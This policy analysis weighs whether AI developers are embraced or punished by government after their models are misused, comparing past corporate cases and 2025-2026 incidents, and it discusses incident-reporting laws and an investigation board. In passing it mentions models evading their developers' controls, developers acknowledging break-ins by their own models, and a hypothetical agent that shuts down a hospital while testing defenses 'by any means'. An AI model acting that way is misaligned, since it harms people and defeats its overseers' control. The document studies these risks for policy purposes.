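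Before USIS, agencies had never halted a contractor's work after it disclosed a breach, according to Nextgov's *Will The Government Shred Your Contract After a Hack?* (2014), and the case made some other contractors fear that they would lose business if they came forward. An AI developer that discovers misuse before anyone else does must also choose whether to disclose it. USIS may have been a special case because of its record, but a company's lawyers would probably still mention it.

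### The cases side by side

The table below covers about three years after each attack. Whether the government could have replaced a company is a judgment made with hindsight.

| Company | Role | Faulted? | Replaceable? | Gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines (2001) | Instrument and victim | Somewhat, for weak screening | Not as an industry | Gained aid, insurance and a limit on liability, but two large carriers went bankrupt |
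| Airport screeners (2001) | Failed defense | Yes | Yes, within about a year | Lost nearly all the work to federal staff |
| Telephone companies (2001) | Supplier of surveillance | Not for the attack; later for helping the NSA | No, they owned the networks | Gained a secret partnership; immunity came in 2008 |
| Google (2010) | Victim | Hardly | Not on its own network | Gained reported NSA help; any lasting ties are secret |
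| Microsoft (2023) | Victim and instrument | Yes, severely | Only slowly and at great cost | Lost some reputation but kept its federal business |
| USIS (2014) | Victim | Yes, mostly for earlier conduct | Yes, though backlogs grew | Lost its OPM contracts and went bankrupt |

The two groups that lost their government work or their market were also the easiest to replace, but six cases cannot establish a rule. They are also a poor sample because they are famous. Many companies must have suffered an attack, helped the FBI for a month and gone back to normal without anyone writing a report about it. Five of the six cases date from 2014 or earlier, and three of those five concern the same attack, which killed almost 3,000 people and changed American politics for years.

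The time limit also affects the results. At the end of 2004, the telephone companies looked uninvolved because their partnership was still secret. Google's relations with the NSA looked much friendlier in early 2013 than they did that October.

A more basic difference is that none of these companies sold a product that could recognize what the attackers wanted and refuse to help. An airliner can't refuse a hijacker. The screeners could have stopped one, and federal staff replaced them. Microsoft's login system comes closest, since it should have rejected the forged tokens, but that only required checking a signature, and the system couldn't consider what the user meant to do. An AI model can read a request and decline it, and its developer can keep a record of every answer. After the hospital attack, the families' lawyers could show a jury the exact requests that the model should have refused,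 which no plaintiff in these older cases could do.

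## What decides whether a developer is embraced, punished or both?

Seven factors seem to matter: how easily agencies can replace the developer, how it gets on with the administration, whether it ignored warnings, who the attackers were, how much harm they did, how they got the model, and who disclosed the attack. Their effects are hard to separate because the factors often occur together. When Chinese state hackers used Claude in 2025, the attackers were foreign, Anthropic disclosed the attack itself and nobody was hurt, so any of these could explain the praise Anthropic got from Congress.

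### How good is the evidence for each condition?

Replaceability is the best-supported explanation, though the evidence for it is only moderate. The airport screeners and USIS were easy to replace and lost their government work, while the telephone companies and Microsoft were hard to replace and kept theirs. The main exception is the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, which began when no other AI company had models running on the department's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, still allowed for exemptions in mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists".

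The same ban shows that a developer can lose its contracts by feuding with the administration, even without an attack. How a feud would combine with an attack is guesswork, because nearly all the evidence comes from one company under one president. An administration may also still want the tools of a developer it dislikes. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House was negotiating for access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security.

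Ignored warnings are the most reliable predictor of blame. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker without telling the police, Microsoft had made avoidable errors before its 2023 breach, and officials thought Anthropic had dismissed their concerns about Fable 5. All three companies drew harsh criticism. But Microsoft and OpenAI kept their federal business, and the export controls on Anthropic ended after 18 days, so there is little evidence that developers lose contracts for ignoring warnings.

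Officials seem to speak more kindly of a developer when the attacker is foreign. House chairmen praised Anthropic in 2025 after Chinese hackers misused its AI, while Canadian ministers were angry with OpenAI after a shooting by a lone attacker. The comparison is weak because people died only in the OpenAI case. Chinese hackers were also behind the Microsoft breach, and a federal board still called it preventable.

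More deaths probably make any reaction faster and stronger, whether supportive or punitive. Congress rescued the airlines within two weeks of September 11, while the theft of data through Claude changed very little. Applying this pattern to AI is an extrapolation, since no known AI misuse attack has killed people on anything like the scale of September 11.

Legislators might also write a threshold into law. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The risk of a school shooting would therefore not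 qualify, regardless of the potential death toll.

There is almost no evidence on whether the way attackers got a model affects how its developer is treated. Frontier developers have had no known disaster involving stolen weights, the files needed to run a copy of the model. In the nearest case, unauthorized users reached the restricted Mythos model through a contractor, and agencies kept using it, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). A theft of weights would probably bring agencies into the company to guard what was left, since the developer couldn't cut off the thief by closing an account. The developer of an open-weight model would have no logs to offer agencies and could not say that the model had been stolen.

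Companies that disclose an attack before anyone else does have had mixed results. Google and Anthropic earned some goodwill by doing so. USIS also came forward but lost its contracts, while Microsoft, which learned of its breach from a customer, kept its business. Early disclosure probably does more for a company's public image than for its ability to win or keep government contracts.

### When does an agency stay?

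An agency's choice can be put as a simple rule. It keeps working with a blamed developer when the loss from switching to the next supplier exceeds the political cost of staying:

(V − R) × T + K > C

V is the yearly value of the developer's model to the agency, R is the yearly value of the best rival's model, and T is the number of years the agency looks ahead. K is the one-time cost of switching. C is the political cost of staying with the developer, such as hostile hearings or an angry White House, measured as the amount officials would give up to avoid it.

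The numbers below are invented, in millions of dollars, with T at two years and C at 80.

| Situation | V | R | K | Loss from switching | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is well behind | 100 | 60 | 30 | 110 | Stay |
| The rival catches up | 100 | 90 | 30 | 50 | Leave |
| The rival is well behind but already installed | 100 | 60 | 5 | 85 | Stay, narrowly |

The agency can leave the blamed developer for a rival whose model is still worse. With K at 30, it leaves once the rival's model is worth more than 75, or more than 62.5 if the rival is already installed. An agency that keeps two suppliers can therefore be much stricter with both. The attack also raises V while the attackers are still active, so an agency might work with a company every day for a month and let its contract lapse a year later.

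Most of K comes from retraining people. Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but the staff who rely on it need much longer to adjust, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* At first, the Pentagon also had no certain substitute. xAI had only recently agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems, and ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* relays doubts that Grok could do everything Claude did.

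By September 2026, the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic was about 90 percent complete, according to Emil Michael, its technology chief. He told reporters, including Vincent, that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer can change every month. He also said that military users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude. Michael has an interest in saying the switch went well. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to features missing from the military platform rather than to the new models.

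The rule does not easily explain the original decision to ban Anthropic. The Pentagon acted while Claude was the only model on its classified systems and, according to CBS News' sources, while the military was using it in the war on Iran. Switching must have looked expensive. The rule could still fit if Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put an enormous value on not letting a supplier restrict the military, which would make C very large. But if C can take any value after the fact, the rule can explain any decision. It is more useful for predicting change. As rivals improve, agencies should drop blamed developers more readily.

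V and C also differ between agencies, even within one department. In April two sources told Axios that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview despite the ban. The NSA's work depends on finding flaws in software, so V was probably higher for it than for most of the department.

Courts and legislators do not follow this rule. A jury in a negligence case has no reason to consider which other company could supply the NSA. The California judge who ruled for Anthropic in August asked whether the ban was lawful, and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court in Washington did give weight to the military's needs, but it was reviewing a national-security decision, not a claim by injured people.

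Legislators are little affected when an agency has to change its software, and they can win votes by acting against an unpopular company. Members of the intelligence committees may hear more about what an agency would lose. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) shows that the rest of Congress is working on its own schedule.

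### Two attacks with the same death toll

Two hypothetical attacks each kill 200 people and cause $3 billion in damage. The developers involved are equally hard to replace and on equally good terms with the White House.

In the first attack, a foreign intelligence service uses Company A's hosted model to disable power and water utilities during a cold week in January. Company A notices on the second day, closes the accounts and calls the FBI before anyone asks. In the second, a lone user carries out a biological attack with help from Company B's model. Company B's reviewers had flagged the account four months earlier but left it open. The company contacts the authorities only after police find the conversations on the attacker's laptop.

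Company A meets most of the conditions for the partnership prediction. Officials have a foreign enemy, and they need the company's staff for as long as the hackers keep opening new accounts. They may also want to share secret information about the hackers with the company. If the utilities sue, Company A can argue that a capable intelligence service would have used another model. Officials are therefore quite likely to speak warmly of the company. A new, lasting contract is much less certain, because none has been publicly linked to the 2025 espionage campaign.

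Company B has less to offer. Its logs would help investigators establish whether the attacker had accomplices, but once they have ruled that out, the urgent work falls to doctors and public-health agencies. The families' lawyers would build their case on the flagged account, and Congress would probably hold hearings about it. Yet Company B might keep its federal contracts, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge, because the agencies that use its model for other work would struggle to replace it.

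Small changes to the facts could reverse these results. If Company A's staff had also dismissed an early alert, it would look more like Microsoft after 2023, which was severely criticized but lost little business. If Company B had three equally good rivals, it could end up like USIS.

### Punishment as leverage

Company B might also come under closer government control than Company A, because officials would have more to threaten it with. They could require a license for its next model or suspend it from federal contracts. To avoid that, the company could offer to give the government early access to its models, assign engineers to work with government testers and report misuse promptly. Officials who still want the model would have good reason to accept the offer without giving up the threat.

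This is roughly how the export controls on Anthropic ended in June 2026. The company was allowed to restore its models in return for closer cooperation, and the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that what Anthropic called collaboration "probably looks like regulation to most of us".

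The punishment also hurt the government, which may help explain why it was short. The NSA had been using the newest version of Mythos and was among those affected when Anthropic switched it off, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). In the rule's terms, the agency lost V during the controls and had no equally good R. A punishment that officials can lift quickly suits them better than a permanent ban because they can change the company's behavior and then get the model back.

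Leverage over one developer can also influence others. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials that month, but said it did not want government access reviews to become the long-term default.

This kind of pressure works only when the company can accept what officials want. Anthropic refused in February to drop its two limits on military use and then went to court, but it accepted more testing in June. Punishment also does little to build the trust that a partnership needs.

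### A law for national-security incidents

Congress could replace such improvised bargains with fixed duties and powers. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a system modeled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help someone without cybersecurity training attack critical infrastructure.

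Any later event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if nobody was harmed. The developer would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it. The agency would coordinate the emergency response. Afterwards, it could demand logs, documents and access to the model to find the cause. It could then order all relevant developers to strengthen their security, including those whose models the attackers had not used.

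Ortega works through an example in which someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of the electricity grid. The developer had claimed that its safeguards could withstand jailbreaks, so it reports the attack, six hours after discovering it. The agency warns the grid and passes details about the attacker to the police. Twenty days after the report, investigators start to work out what went wrong and find a new way around the filter that checks users' requests. The agency then orders developers to test future models against similar tricks and to cover this type of attack in their national security cases.

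Such a law would improve on what happened in June 2026. Both sides would know the deadline beforehand, the agency would have to investigate before it ordered lasting changes, and a company could challenge an order in court if Congress provided for that. Nuclear regulators already require some reports within an hour. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, they also stationed permanent inspectors at every American plant, which is a precedent for supervising a whole industry much more closely after an accident.

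There are good objections, some of which Ortega raises:

- *Companies could promise less.* A developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. Ortega suggests letting the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, but an agency that can reject a case comes close to having the power to license models.
- *The 24 hours start only at discovery.* A company that monitors its users poorly would discover fewer incidents. Ortega leaves open how actively developers must look.
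- *There could be far too many reports.* People find new jailbreaks constantly, and the proposal has no standard of proof for when an event "weakens" a claim. Officials might miss the serious reports among thousands of trivial ones.
- *Open-weight models are left out.* Ortega mentions only the possibility of making whoever hosts the model responsible.
- *The agency might lack the skill or restraint.* Ortega wants orders to be proportionate but does not work out how anyone would judge that. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, developers could reasonably fear that officials would use safety orders to win other arguments.

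The Tumbler Ridge case would probably fall outside the system, because the proposal covers only the most extreme threats to national security. A school shooting can lead to years of lawsuits without being such a threat.

Anthropic's draft bill would give the government less power. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would periodically examine the companies and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That worry is fair, given that the government had recently forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The bill's high threshold would protect developers from another improvised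 order, but it could also keep officials from acting until the evidence of danger was overwhelming.

### Calling an accident an attack

If developers get more sympathy after attacks than after accidents, they have a reason to describe accidents as attacks. Whether an incident is an attack or an accident could also affect liability under the draft SAFE AI Act, which covers unintended actions by models.

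Officials can have similar motives, since an attack makes it easier to excuse a failed pre-release test or justify secrecy. But officials who want more control over a developer may prefer to emphasize its negligence.

A developer and its customer are more likely to emphasize facts selectively than to lie, because knowingly making a false statement to federal investigators is a crime. Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to test a supplier's defenses "by any means", and the agent shuts down a hospital. The developer could truthfully stress that the customer's instruction was reckless, while the customer could truthfully stress that nobody had asked for a shutdown.

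So far there is no good evidence that a frontier developer has relabeled an accident in this way. In 2026 OpenAI corrected the early belief that outsiders had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic, Meta and Google also acknowledged break-ins by their own models. Some incentives also discourage relabeling. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber insurance policies in its market to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks, so a company that blames a foreign government may weaken its own insurance claim.

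A law can reduce the temptation by imposing the same duties for misuse and loss of control. Anthropic's draft has one threshold for cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that evade control. Ortega's national security cases could likewise cover both, so a developer would have to report an incident however it classified it. But the public, juries and foreign governments would still care which of the two had happened, and someone has to establish the facts.

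The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, is a useful model. It can inspect wreckage, read maintenance records and interview staff, but it cannot regulate airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to turn the board's findings into rules. This separation makes it easier for the board to criticize the regulator as well as the companies. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies somewhat less reason to hide things from it, although courts can admit its investigators' factual findings.

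Even in aviation, though, whether a crash is treated as an accident or an attack can determine who leads the investigation. The NTSB must give priority to the FBI if the attorney general finds that a crash may have been an intentional crime. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people, the FBI spent 16 months looking for evidence of a bomb or missile. The NTSB concluded in 2000 that fuel vapor in a tank had exploded, probably because of a short circuit.

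An AI investigation board would therefore need its own access to the evidence from the start, even while the FBI pursued a suspect. Congress could require developers to preserve logs, model versions and safeguard alerts as soon as they learned of a serious incident. Zero-retention agreements would need an exception, or there might be nothing to preserve. Investigators with security clearances could examine secret intelligence about the attackers and still publish what the model did, which alerts the company had missed and whether officials had known about the problem.

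The board would also need protection from the people it criticized. The Cyber Safety Review Board lost all its members in 2025, and President Trump removed an NTSB member that May. Fixed terms would help only if courts enforced them. A rule requiring the board to publish its findings on the cause within a year would be harder to evade quietly, because everyone could see when a report was late.
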